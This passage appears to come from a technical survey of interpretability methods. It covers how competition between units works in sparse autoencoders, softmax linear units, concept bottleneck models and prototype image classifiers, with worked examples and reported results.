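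Bussmann and colleagues found that some tokens activated only one latent in trained SAEs, while others activated more than 80. Many of the tokens with very few active latents were the beginning-of-text marker, which carries little information. With the same average number of active latents per token, BatchTopK reconstructed activations from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B more accurately than top-k. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether its latents were easier to interpret.

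The shared budget makes unrelated inputs compete. If the second input in the example had the scores (2.5, 1.9, 0), BatchTopK would keep the 2.5 and the 2, and the first input would lose its 1.8. The same activation can therefore get a different code depending on what else is in the batch. If the SAE ran on one token at a time, BatchTopK would become ordinary top-k.

Researchers therefore replace the budget with a fixed threshold after training. Bussmann and colleagues average the smallest surviving value from each of several batches. In the two batches above, the smallest surviving values are 1.8 and 2, so the threshold is 1.9. The scores (2, 1.8, −1) then always give (2, 0, 0). *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the same conversion, as does *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which studies the damage from choosing too small a budget. Latents no longer compete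 when the converted SAE runs, but they did compete during the training that produced its dictionary.

A function that keeps a score unchanged above a threshold and sets it to zero below is called a *JumpReLU*. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train SAEs with this function from the start and learn a separate threshold θ for each latent:

zᵢ = aᵢ if aᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

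With thresholds of 0.5, the example gives (2, 1.8, 0), and changing the first or third score cannot affect the second latent. The thresholds remove small positive scores that occur when a feature is absent, without lowering the values of latents whose scores exceed the thresholds.

To keep the code sparse, Rajamanoharan and colleagues add a penalty of λ for each latent that is on, whatever its value. A tiny change in a threshold usually switches nothing on or off, so the loss on a single input has no useful gradient for the threshold. But the average loss over many inputs changes smoothly, and they estimate its slope from the scores that fall in a narrow window around the threshold. The threshold goes up if switching the latent on for those borderline inputs reduces the error by less than λ, and down if it reduces the error by more.

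Latents still compete indirectly in this procedure, but only during training and only through the reconstruction. The benefit of switching a latent on depends on the error the other latents leave, so if another latent already accounts for the same part of the activation, the benefit is smaller and the threshold tends to rise.

The three designs are closely related. Gao and colleagues point out that a top-k SAE without an encoder offset is a JumpReLU SAE whose threshold moves with each input so that exactly k latents pass. For the example scores and k = 1, any threshold from 1.8 up to just below 2 lets exactly one latent pass. *Priors in Time* (2025) derives a similar relation from the optimisation problem behind each rule. In effect, top-k sets the penalty for activating a latent separately for each input, while BatchTopK sets one penalty for the whole batch.

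Which cutoff an SAE uses seems to matter less than having one. On Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU SAEs rebuilt activations at least as well as top-k SAEs, and that randomly chosen latents from the two were about equally interpretable. Bussmann and colleagues got lower reconstruction error with BatchTopK than with JumpReLU on both of their models, but on Gemma 2 2B, JumpReLU did less harm to the model's next-token predictions at two of the three sparsity levels. BatchTopK is easier to tune because researchers can set the average number of active latents directly, while with JumpReLU they have to try several values of λ to reach the number they want.

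### Competition inside the network

All of these rules can be part of an interpretability method that leaves the network unchanged, but researchers have also built competition into networks themselves. Toussaint (2002), in *On model selection and the disability of neural networks to decompose tasks*, trained a network with four hidden units to give opposite answers to two patterns, showing it one pattern 100 times in a row before switching to the other. An ordinary network partly forgot the pattern it was not seeing, while a network whose hidden units competed through a sharp softmax hardly forgot it. The gradient formula may explain this. When a unit's share sᵢ is close to zero, sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) and sᵢsⱼ are too, so training on one pattern barely changes the units that handle the other.

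Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried competition in full-size language models, before SAEs became the usual tool. They hoped to make single neurons easier to interpret by pushing each feature into a neuron of its own. In the MLP blocks, they replaced the standard activation function with the *softmax linear unit* (SoLU), which multiplies each score by its softmax share:

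SoLU(aᵢ) = aᵢ × sᵢ

The example scores become 1.07, 0.79 and −0.03. A feature concentrated in one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), barely changes. A feature spread over four neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size in each. This penalizes the network for spreading features out.

At first, models with SoLU performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues then added a *layer norm* after the SoLU, a step that subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides the results by their standard deviation. With this change, SoLU models performed about as well as ordinary ones at every size up to 50 billion parameters.

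To measure interpretability, some of the researchers looked at text on which a neuron fired strongly, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron and marked it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. The share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60% in models with 1 to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the 64-layer model. With 60 neurons from each model, the increase in the 64-layer model amounts to five neurons, which could easily be chance.

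Competition probably accounts for only part of the gain. A 16-layer model with the extra layer norm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model.

The layer norm also undoes much of the competition. Its output doesn't change when every number in its input is divided by the same amount, so the softmax total S cancels. For example, SoLU turns (4, 4, 0, 0) into about (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) into about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), but the layer norm turns both into (1, 1, −1, −1). A feature that SoLU suppresses can therefore return to full size if no stronger feature is present.

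Elhage and colleagues warned that SoLU might make some features easier to see by hiding others in small activations, making those harder to find than in an ordinary model. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Far more of the weak activations were unrelated to those words after the layer norm than before it. The check was informal and not blinded, but it is consistent with performance recovering once the layer norm made spread-out features usable again.

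Elhage and colleagues later noted that they had become more pessimistic about their measure because it is based only on a neuron's strongest activations. A neuron can respond to one thing when it fires strongly and to many things when it fires weakly, and training with SoLU creates an incentive for such neurons to develop.

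## Should the concepts in a concept bottleneck compete?

In a concept bottleneck, people choose the concepts and label them in the training data, so they often know in advance which ones exclude one another. For example, a bird's wing can't be both mainly black and mainly yellow, but a bird with either wing color could have a long bill. The designer can use this knowledge to decide which concepts should compete.

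The part of the model that scores the concepts is the concept predictor, and the part that turns the scores into an answer, such as the bird's species, is the label predictor. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, describe three ways to train them:

- Independent training teaches the label predictor from the true concepts.
- Sequential training starts with the concept predictor, then teaches the label predictor from its scores.
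- Joint training adjusts both parts at once to reduce a weighted sum of the concept error and the label error.

The original 2020 design by Koh and colleagues turns a concept with k possible values into k separate yes-or-no concepts, each with its own sigmoid (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025, *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*). CUB, a standard dataset of photographs of 200 bird species, has 112 such concepts, which *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) sorts into 27 groups of alternatives. A sigmoid layer has no built-in link between "black wing" and "brown wing", so the network has to learn from the data that they rarely occur together.

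A softmax over the whole layer would be a poor fit for these concepts. If a bird has one true concept in each of 27 groups, those concepts have to share a total of 1, which leaves about 4% for each. With a separate softmax for each group, the values within each group sum to 1. CREAM, a model by Kalampalikis and colleagues, does this and keeps sigmoids for concepts that have no mutually exclusive alternatives. The concepts within a group still have to exclude each other. A magpie's wing is black and white, so a softmax over wing colours only makes sense if the concept means the main colour.

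### Correcting one concept by hand

In an *intervention*, a user overwrites a concept that the model has wrong, and the label predictor then computes a new answer. Suppose the scores are 2 for a black wing, 1 for a brown wing, 0 for a yellow wing and 2 for a short bill. The user sees that the wing is brown and raises that concept's output to 0.95. The table shows the layer's outputs before and after this change, assuming the layer recalculates any softmax.

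| Layer | Black wing | Brown wing | Yellow wing | Short bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoids | 0.88 → 0.88 | 0.73 → 0.95 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.88 → 0.88 |
| Softmax over the whole layer | 0.40 → 0.02 | 0.15 → 0.95 | 0.05 → 0.00 | 0.40 → 0.02 |
| Softmax over the wing colours | 0.67 → 0.04 | 0.24 → 0.95 | 0.09 → 0.01 | 0.88 → 0.88 |

With sigmoids, the wing is now both black and brown, and the user needs a second correction to turn black off. The whole-layer softmax removes the contradiction but also removes the short bill, which the user didn't mention. Only the group softmax turns black off and keeps the short bill.

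To get 0.95 from a softmax, the model has to find the score that produces it. Kalampalikis and colleagues derive this score as

a = ln(c / (1 − c)) + ln(sum of exp(score) over the rivals)

where c is the corrected value. For the brown wing, this gives 2.94 + 2.13 = 5.07. If the user instead overwrote the output without recalculating the softmax, the three colours would add up to 1.71, and the label predictor would receive a kind of input it had never seen in training.

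Neither the formula nor the inverse of a sigmoid has a finite value at c = 1. Koh and colleagues therefore set a concept's score to the 95th percentile of its usual values to mark it as present, and to the 5th percentile to mark it as absent.

On CUB, Kalampalikis and colleagues found that correcting about 20 groups of concepts improved accuracy as much as correcting almost 90 single concepts. The saving comes mainly from knowing which concepts belong to each group, which doesn't require a softmax. Given a list of mutually exclusive colours, software can switch off the others when a user confirms one, whatever function the layer uses. Koh and colleagues also corrected concepts in groups, and *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) follows the same procedure and reports that accuracy rose with each group corrected.

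A better argument for the group softmax is that it may make concept predictions more accurate before anyone corrects them. On CUB, a version of CREAM that passed only concepts to the label predictor got 85.7% of concepts right, compared with 80.9% for a standard bottleneck. It was slightly worse at predicting the species (71.1% against 73.8%). CREAM also controls which concepts can draw on the same information, so the softmax may not explain all of the difference.

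### Leakage

Concept scores can contain information about the label that the concepts themselves do not, which is called *leakage*. Mahinpei and colleagues give an extreme example in which a model classifies handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always false and could not help. A label predictor that used the concept scores was still right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is possible because a 6 and a 7 can get different scores for "is a 4" even though neither is a 4.

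In a second study, they tested leakage with concepts that exclude one another. The data were points on a plane, so each had two features, and each point belonged to exactly one of three concepts, with 300 points per concept. About 60% of the points had a positive label, and the boundary between positive and negative cut across the concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues trained four small networks, each with three hidden layers of 32 units:

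| Input | Output | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True concepts (one-hot) | Label | 74.5% |
| The two features | Concept | 87.0% |
| Predicted concept scores | Label | 95.9% |
| The two features | Label | 99.3% |

The 74.5% measures how well the concepts predict the label. A one-hot code for three concepts has only three possible values, so the network has to predict the same label for every point that shares a concept. It learned to predict "positive" for two of the concepts and "negative" for the third.

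The full bottleneck, which Mahinpei and colleagues trained sequentially, reached 95.9% accuracy even though its concept predictor was trained without the labels. The predictor's scores picked the wrong concept for 13% of data points, yet they predicted the label 21 percentage points more accurately than the true concepts did. This extra accuracy is leakage. A model without any concepts reached 99.3%, so the scores had kept most of the information about where each data point was. The three concepts don't explain the label well, though the small drop from 99.3% to 95.9% might suggest that they do.

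Exclusivity did not prevent this because it still left two numbers free to vary. The three target scores for each point add up to 1, so the predicted scores lie on a plane. The data had two features, so two numbers were enough to preserve the position of each point. For example, the scores (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) both select the first concept, but one point is closer to the second concept and the other is closer to the third. When Mahinpei and colleagues plotted the scores, the original arrangement of the points was only mildly distorted.

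In this study, the concepts were mutually exclusive in the data, but the concept predictor had linear outputs and could have given high scores to all three. With sigmoid outputs, label accuracy fell to 89.5%, still 15 points above what the true concepts allow. Mahinpei and colleagues write that a softmax behaves the same way, but they give no accuracy for it. A softmax over three concepts still has two free values, so it could leak information in the same way.

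Kalampalikis and colleagues measured leakage with a softmax, on small images of clothes from ten classes. They used eight concepts in two groups, such as "tops" and "shoes". These concepts cannot distinguish between T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, or between sandals, sneakers and ankle boots. With perfect concepts, a model can get four classes right but has to guess among three options for each of the other six, so its best possible accuracy is 60%, and anything above that is leakage.

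With sigmoids, accuracy was 90.3%, a leak of 30.3 points. With a softmax in each group, it was 67.6%, a leak of 7.6 points, although this varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 7.8). Competition therefore seems to reduce leakage without reliably stopping it. Restricting which concepts each class could use, so that "T-shirt" depended only on "tops", removed the measured leak with either function.

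Leakage can also make corrections harmful. A standard bottleneck reached 91.2% accuracy on these images, but its accuracy fell towards 60% as simulated users replaced its concept scores with the true values. Each correction made the concepts more accurate but removed some of the hidden information the label predictor relied on.

Concepts also leak when they are free to overlap. Mahinpei and colleagues jointly trained a bottleneck on three independent yes-or-no concepts and tested how well each concept's score predicted the other two. The predictions scored around 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

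### Hard concepts

The usual remedy for leakage is to give the label predictor only the decision about each concept. In an exclusive group, the highest-scoring concept becomes 1 and the others become 0. These *hard* concepts would prevent leakage in the toy study, because the label predictor would again have only three possible inputs. Its accuracy should then fall back to around 74.5%. This is a large drop, but the lost accuracy came from information that was never part of the concepts.

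Like an argmax, hard concepts don't show how close a decision was. Mahinpei and colleagues argue that soft scores help with debugging, because if they predict the label much better than hard concepts do, the list of concepts probably needs to change.

Hard concepts can still leak if many can be on at once. Mahinpei and colleagues showed this with meaningless concepts, each defined by a random flat boundary through the space of pixel values. The task was to tell whether a handwritten 0, 1, 6 or 7 was even. A network given the pixels did this with 99% accuracy.

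| Random concepts | Accuracy with hard concepts | Accuracy with soft concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A hundred independent yes-or-no concepts can produce up to 2^100 different codes, enough to give almost every image its own, while a hundred exclusive concepts can produce only 100. Exclusivity therefore limits leakage, but only if the concepts are also hard, meaning each is either on or off rather than a probability.

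On real images, how much classification accuracy hard models lose depends on the task. Kalampalikis and colleagues compared a standard bottleneck on CUB with two hard models that also represent dependencies between concepts. The hard models named the species three to seven points less accurately, but they got 90% and 94% of the concepts right, against 81% for the standard model. On the clothing images, with enough concepts to identify every class, the hard version of CREAM was only about one point less accurate than the soft version.

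### Was there ever a bottleneck?

Almudévar and colleagues argue that leakage follows from the training objective, which requires each score to contain enough information to predict its concept but doesn't penalise extra information. In the worst case, a single score could encode the whole input and still satisfy the objective. They conclude that the concept layer is not really a bottleneck, and that interventions on it are unreliable because changing a score may also change whatever else it encodes.

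Almudévar and colleagues instead add a third term to the loss, which penalises the distance between each score and a fixed target that depends only on the true concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 or −3. For a concept with several values, it is a one-hot code multiplied by 3, so the concept doesn't have to be split into separate yes-or-no questions. Every brown wing then has the same target, so the loss penalises a score that also varies with the bird's size or the background. A softmax doesn't penalise this variation, because it fixes only the total of the shares, which can still vary among birds with the same wing colour. During training, they also add random noise to the scores, which should make small differences harder to exploit.

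### Penalising the number of concepts in use

A model can also encourage exclusivity without any groups. Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, attach small modules to the layers of a language model and let the label predictor see only the concept values these modules produce. Nobody labels the concepts in advance. One term in the loss, the *exclusivity loss*, is the entropy of concept use for each example:

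pⱼ = |cⱼ| / (|c₁| + |c₂| + |c₃| + …)

loss = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + …)

Here cⱼ is the value of concept j, and pⱼ is its share of the total. The loss is 0 if a text uses one concept, 0.69 if it uses two equally, and 1.39 if it uses four equally. Doubling every value doubles an L1 penalty but leaves this loss unchanged.

Under this loss, all concepts compete with each other, even those that belong together. Ranjbar and colleagues tested the loss on comments that can express several of 28 emotions at once. For "Lol! But I love your last name though", their model gave both amusement and love a probability of 0.87. Switching off the concepts that supported each label cut amusement to 0.11 and love to 0.13. A one-hot code would have had to use a single concept for both emotions.

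The exclusivity loss had little effect. The ten most active of the 672 concepts accounted for 13.0% of total use with the loss and 12.0% without it. Removing the L1 penalty instead lowered the figure to 7.6%, so that penalty did more to concentrate use in a few concepts. Prediction was slightly better without the exclusivity loss (a macro-F1 of 0.462 against 0.453), but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. Ranjbar and colleagues gave the loss a very small weight, so these results don't show what strong pressure towards a single concept would do.

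### Learning which concepts exclude one another

When the groups are unknown, a model can estimate the correlations between concepts from the data. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) models the concept scores with a multivariate normal distribution, so that correcting one concept also shifts the concepts correlated with it. For example, if the scores for black and brown wings each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.6, raising the brown score from 1 to 3 lowers the expected black score by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, from 2 to 0.8. After a sigmoid, black drops from 0.88 to 0.69. This correction is much weaker than the group softmax's, but it doesn't require anyone to declare the two colours incompatible.

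Sui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReCBM*, represent exclusion separately from other relations. Their model learns how strongly each pair of concepts tends to co-occur, how strongly one implies the other, and how strongly they exclude each other. It then adjusts uncertain concepts over several rounds, using evidence from the more reliable ones. The exclusion evidence against a concept is proportional to

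max(pᵢ + pⱼ − 1, 0)

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the probabilities of the two concepts. If black is at 0.88 and brown at 0.95, the result is 0.83, and both come under pressure. If they are at 0.3 and 0.6, the result is zero. Concepts therefore compete only when they contradict each other, and unlike in a softmax, all of them can be absent.

To test this, Sui and colleagues flipped half of the predicted concepts and marked the flipped ones as unreliable. They then measured label accuracy with and without each kind of relation, on CUB and on images of white blood cells:

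| Relations in the model | Blood cells | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 76.0% | 40.1% |
| No exclusion | 65.9% | 37.1% |
| No co-occurrence | 59.8% | 28.7% |
| Exclusion only | 50.3% | 10.7% |
| None | 13.9% | 0.1% |

Exclusion relations helped on average, but less than co-occurrence relations did. The gain from exclusion is uncertain because there were only three runs and the results without it varied widely (a standard deviation of 7.3 points on blood cells and 3.2 on CUB). When Sui and colleagues set half of the concepts to a neutral 0.5 instead of flipping them, removing exclusion made almost no difference. There was little to correct, since even the model without any relations reached 91.8% on blood cells and 66.2% on CUB.

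They also simulated a user who can tell that a concept is wrong but doesn't know the right value, which an ordinary intervention would need. Both concept and label accuracy rose as the user marked more of the flipped concepts as unreliable.

Sui and colleagues' model averaged 57.6% label accuracy across three data sets and all levels of concept flipping, compared with 36.1% for the stochastic model and 28.7% for an independently trained standard bottleneck. The comparison favours their model because they had trained it to repair flipped concepts. When concepts were missing, the stochastic model reached only 38.5%, against 66.5% for the standard one, so modelling correlations does not always help.

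A model can also learn relations that are accidents of its training data. Sui and colleagues set the initial strength of exclusion between two concepts by comparing how often they occur together with how often they would if they were independent. If 30% of birds had black wings and 40% had short bills, independence would predict both in 12% of birds. If the training set happened to contain none, the model would start out treating the two as almost mutually exclusive, even though a bird can have both. Some of the strongest exclusions the model learned on CUB are between real alternatives, such as "small" and "medium" size. But one of its strongest implications is that a bird with a yellow forehead has a bill shorter than its head, which is a pattern in this collection of birds rather than a rule. A user who corrected the forehead colour could therefore also change the model's prediction about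 the bill.

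## What does winner-take-all assignment do to prototypes and image parts?

A concept bottleneck needs people to label its concepts. A *prototype classifier* learns concepts from images labelled only with a class, such as a bird species, and illustrates each one with a patch from a training image. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet. It classifies an image in four steps:

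1. An image network turns the image into a 7-by-7 grid of activations, one for each location.
2. ProtoPNet measures the squared distance d² between each activation and each *prototype*, a learned vector of the same length. It converts the distance into a similarity score, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant. The closer the match, the higher the score.
3. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest score in the grid.
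4. For each class, it adds up these scores using learned weights, and the class with the highest total wins.

ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each class, so it has 2,000 for the 200 species in CUB. For a photo of a red-bellied woodpecker, one of that species' prototypes matched the head with a score of 6.5, another matched the wing with a score of 4.4, and both matches counted as evidence. ProtoPNet's accuracy on CUB was between 76.1% and 80.2%, depending on the image network, and at most 3.5 points below that of the same network without prototypes.

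Locations compete in step 3, but prototypes don't. Any number of them can match an image, or even the same location.

### Prototypes that repeat one another

ProtoPNet's training loss rewards each image for having a patch close to at least one prototype of its own class, and penalises patches close to the prototypes of other classes. Neither term keeps prototypes of the same class apart, so once one wing prototype fits every image of a species, the other nine can be near-copies of it. Copies also distort the total by counting the same evidence more than once. Three identical wing prototypes, each with a score of 4.4 and a weight of 1, would contribute 13.2, twice as much as the head.

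Some prototypes do nearly duplicate one another. In Chen and colleagues' own example of a Florida jay, the three nearest prototypes are all wings. *Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) shows a class in which six of the ten prototypes respond to nearly the same wing pattern. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues) also describes prototypes as usually repetitive.

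Lin and Wright's remedy gives each of a class's ten prototypes its own attention head, which combines information across locations in its own way. The first prototype of every class uses only the first head's output, the second uses only the second head's, and so on. An extra loss discourages prototypes from matching the output of other heads. All ten can still match the same image, so the prototypes specialise without competing.

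The diversity score falls when prototypes for the same part overlap in space or when most prototypes are concentrated on a few parts. The score rose from 0.15 for ProtoPNet to 0.28, and accuracy on CUB rose from 76.1% to 81.6%. Adding masks of the bird to penalise responses to the background raised diversity to 0.43 and barely changed accuracy, so more than half of the total gain in diversity came from the masks. The ablations vary the strength of the losses but not the link between heads and prototypes, so it's unclear how much the link contributes.

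*Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) introduced ProtoPool, in which prototypes compete for slots during training. Its classes share a pool of 202 prototypes, and each class has up to ten slots to fill from the pool. Every slot starts with a probability for each prototype, and Gumbel-softmax gradually concentrates the probability on one. After training, the assignment is fixed, and all the slots of a class can match the same image.

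Another loss penalises assigning the same prototype to two slots of a class. It compares the slots' probabilities, not the prototype vectors, so two near-identical prototypes from the pool could still fill two slots. But sharing prototypes between classes means the model needs far fewer of them. With the same type of image network, ProtoPool reached 80.3% accuracy on CUB with 202 prototypes, compared with 79.5% for a ProtoPNet with 1,655.

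### One winner at each location

In PIP-Net (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023), prototypes compete for each image location through a softmax. The model then takes each prototype's highest share anywhere in the image as its *presence score*.

Unlike the shares at a location, the presence scores don't have to add up to 1. Nauta and colleagues give an example with scores of 0.9, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.8 and 1.0, in which three prototypes are clearly present. A head and a wing can both score close to 1 because they win in different places, so the code is nearly exclusive at each location but overlapping for the image as a whole. Nauta and colleagues chose not to normalise the presence scores because normalising them would mean that finding one part changed the scores of parts elsewhere.

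A softmax alone could split a location between several prototypes, so PIP-Net also has an *alignment loss*. It compares the shares at a location in two altered versions of the same image:

loss = −log(s₁t₁ + s₂t₂ + s₃t₃ + …)

Here s and t are the shares in the two versions. If both versions give two prototypes shares of 0.6 and 0.4, the loss is −log(0.52) = 0.65, even though the versions agree perfectly. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1 in both, the loss is 0.20, and it reaches zero only if the same prototype has a share of 1 in both versions. A single prototype could meet this condition by having a share of 1 everywhere, so another loss requires every prototype to appear somewhere in each batch of images.

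Nauta and colleagues compared designs on CUB by accuracy, the number of prototypes that matter for one prediction across all classes, and *purity*. Purity is how often the ten image patches that best match a prototype contain the same labelled body part.

| Design | Accuracy | Prototypes per prediction | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 2,000 | 0.46 |
| ProtoPool | 85.5% | 202 | 0.36 |
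| PIP-Net (ResNet) | 82.0% | 12 | 0.65 |
| PIP-Net (ConvNeXt) | 84.3% | 10 | 0.93 |

Only four or five of PIP-Net's prototypes support the predicted class, compared with ten in ProtoPNet. ProtoPool's low purity suggests that removing surplus prototypes does not make the remaining ones purer.

Competition at each location explains only part of PIP-Net's purity. The first stage of training uses the softmax and the two losses above, without class labels. After this stage, purity was 0.60 with the ConvNeXt network but only 0.29 with the ResNet, well below ProtoPNet. Both networks had the same competition, so the choice of network and the later training with labels must also affect purity.

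*ProtoP-OD* (Rath-Manakidis, Strothmann and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to object detection, the task of finding and naming every object in a picture. Its model describes each location using 300 prototypes before detecting objects. Training uses a softmax or sparsemax on some images and an argmax on others, so the rest of the network learns to work from the winning prototype alone. In one photo, different prototypes dominated on people's heads, bodies and ties, and in the spaces between people.

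Winner-take-all assignment gives every location a prototype, even if the location contains nothing of interest, so background areas tend to go to prototypes of common classes. Stronger competition may also reduce accuracy. A sparsemax version with about eight active prototypes on average had a detection score of 36.7 out of 100, while a softmax version, in which all 300 prototypes are active to some degree, scored 40.7. However, the softmax version also used a larger image network.

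### A striped wing

Competition for locations works well for parts because a head and a wing are usually in different places, but colour and texture are in the same place as their part. Suppose a patch shows a white wing with dark stripes, and a model's prototypes for "wing", "stripes" and "white" score 3, 2.5 and 2 on it. All three are correct.

| Rule at the patch | Wing | Stripes | White |
|---|---|---|---|
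| Independent scores | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Softmax | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Sparsemax | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Argmax | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An argmax labels a patch of striped white wing only as "wing". If the bird also has a plain white belly, "white" can win there, and the description of the whole image becomes "wing, white". If the wing is the only striped part, the description leaves out "stripes". An explanation therefore mentions a property that lost on the wing only if that property wins elsewhere on the bird.

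The model could instead learn a "striped white wing" prototype. It would then need a separate prototype for each combination of part, texture and colour, just as a one-hot code needs a separate unit for each combination of colour and shape. The problem is smaller for prototypes because it affects only properties that share a location.

Nauta and colleagues mention that some PIP-Net prototypes seem to represent a colour, such as "anything bright blue", and these have to compete with prototypes for parts. *LucidPPN* (2024) avoids that conflict by processing colour in one branch of the network and shape and texture in another.

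### Separating the part from its appearance

DisParQ, described by Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DisParQ*, keeps a single winner at each location but records the winner's appearance separately. It works on top of a frozen image network, DINOv2, and trains without class or part labels:

1. At each location, a softmax makes 1,024 concept prototypes compete.
2. DisParQ averages each concept's share over the whole image and keeps the 16 concepts with the highest averages.
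3. These 16 compete again at each location, and the location gets the label of the winner.
4. For each concept that was kept, DisParQ averages the activations in its region, subtracts the prototype, and replaces the difference with the nearest entry in a codebook for that concept. This entry is the concept's *attribute*.
5. A decoder uses only the label map and the attributes to predict the frozen network's summary of the image.

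For the striped wing, the label could be "wing" and the attribute "white with dark stripes". The three properties would no longer compete, but the attribute is a code that people must interpret from examples. The attributes hold a lot of information. With them, a linear classifier trained on the decoder's output reached 83.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 83.4% for the frozen network. Without them, the classifier's accuracy was 12.2 points lower.

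Concepts also compete across the image in step 2. The shares at each location add up to 1, so their averages over the image do too. A concept that wins on 1% of the locations has an average of about 0.01, which should favor large areas of background over small parts such as eyes. During training, DisParQ adjusts the averages so that all concepts get used, which may reduce this bias.

Pardyl and colleagues compared methods on PartImageNet, a set of photos in which 40 kinds of object part are outlined. All the methods in this table used DINOv2 and at most 16 concepts per image, without class labels. ProtoQuant is another prototype model.

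| Method | One label per location | Agreement with parts | Consistency | Part retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k SAE | No | 36.0 | 9.8 | 58.3% |
| PIP-Net, first stage | Partly | 34.3 | 10.2 | 66.6% |
| ProtoQuant, first stage | Partly | 56.3 | 7.3 | 79.2% |
| DisParQ | Yes | 62.3 | 16.3 | 79.7% |

Agreement is an adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for a random grouping and 100 for a perfect one. Consistency measures whether a concept covers the same part in different images. Part retrieval measures how often a region shows the same part as the region in another image with the most similar concepts.

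DisParQ had the best results on all three measures, but the table doesn't isolate the effect of competition. PIP-Net's softmax did slightly worse than the top-k SAE on agreement but clearly better on retrieval. The methods also differ in their losses, dictionary sizes and map resolutions. The benchmark may favour exclusive labels because its outlines divide an object into parts, so a latent for "striped" that fires correctly on wings and tails would count as a poor part detector.

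Purity scores vary a lot between setups. When Pardyl and colleagues trained PIP-Net fully on DINOv2, its purity on CUB was 47%, about half of what Nauta and colleagues reported with ConvNeXt. DisParQ reached 54.5%.

In a user study with 120 people, participants matched DisParQ's concepts to the correct region of a new image 69% of the time, compared with 60% for PIP-Net's concepts. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

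### Scenes with known objects and parts

Artificial images allow a stricter test because their contents are known exactly. Slot attention, from *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020), divides such images into objects. Its slots, which are unrelated to ProtoPool's, are vectors that start at random and can each come to represent any object in the image. In each of three rounds, the slots compete for every location through a softmax, and each slot then updates using a weighted average of the locations it has won. *When Slots Compete* (2026) describes the procedure as a learned version of soft k-means.

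A slot can hold an object's colour, shape and position together, so these properties don't compete, but objects do. Locatello and colleagues trained the model to reconstruct images without telling it where the objects were. They then compared its divisions with the true ones, again using the adjusted Rand index and ignoring the background:

| Method | CLEVR6 | Multi-dSprites | Tetrominoes |
|---|---|---|---|
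| Slot attention | 98.8 | 91.3 | 99.5 |
| IODINE | 98.8 | 76.7 | 99.2 |
| Slot MLP | 60.4 | 60.3 | 25.1 |

CLEVR6 contains rendered scenes with up to six simple solids, and the other two datasets contain flat shapes. Slot MLP computes all the slots in a single pass through an ordinary network. The large gap between it and slot attention suggests that having slots compete over several rounds helps, but Slot MLP lacks both the competition and the repetition, so the comparison can't show which one matters. IODINE, an older method, also refines its slots repeatedly and did as well as slot attention on two of the three datasets. It uses the same type of decoder as slot attention, in which slots compete for pixels in the reconstructed image.

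Slot attention usually spread a uniform background across all the slots instead of giving it its own slot, probably as a side effect of the softmax.

These scores concern whole objects. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) looked at parts in *FunnyBirds*, where they created 50 artificial bird species from four beaks, three pairs of eyes, four pairs of feet, nine tails and six pairs of wings. They examined 1,000 image patches that ProtoPNet had matched to its prototypes. Only 51% of the patches showed any of the same parts as the prototype's own patch, 26% showed no part of the bird, and 18.5% contained four or five of the bird's five parts.

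ProtoPNet's overlapping prototypes therefore recovered the true parts poorly. Hesse and colleagues did not test competing prototypes, so their results don't show whether competition would have helped. The best evidence that it helps comes from real photos with part labels. PIP-Net and DisParQ did better on most measures there than ProtoPNet and the top-k SAE, but they also differ from those methods in ways other than competition.

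### One prototype for the whole decision

*ProtoSolo* (Peng, He and Chen, 2025) makes prototypes compete across the whole image instead of at each location. Each class still has ten prototypes, but only the one with the highest score counts. For the woodpecker, the head's 6.5 would count, but not the wing's 4.4. Copies of a prototype therefore no longer inflate the score.

The explanation for a class then consists of a single prototype. On CUB, this came with lower accuracy than ProtoPNet, 74.9% against 79.2%. On photos of 196 car models, ProtoSolo reached 89.5%, the best result in the main comparison. But Peng, He and Chen had also dropped ProtoPNet's usual step of replacing prototypes with real training patches. ProtoPNet trained without that step reached 89.9% on the cars.

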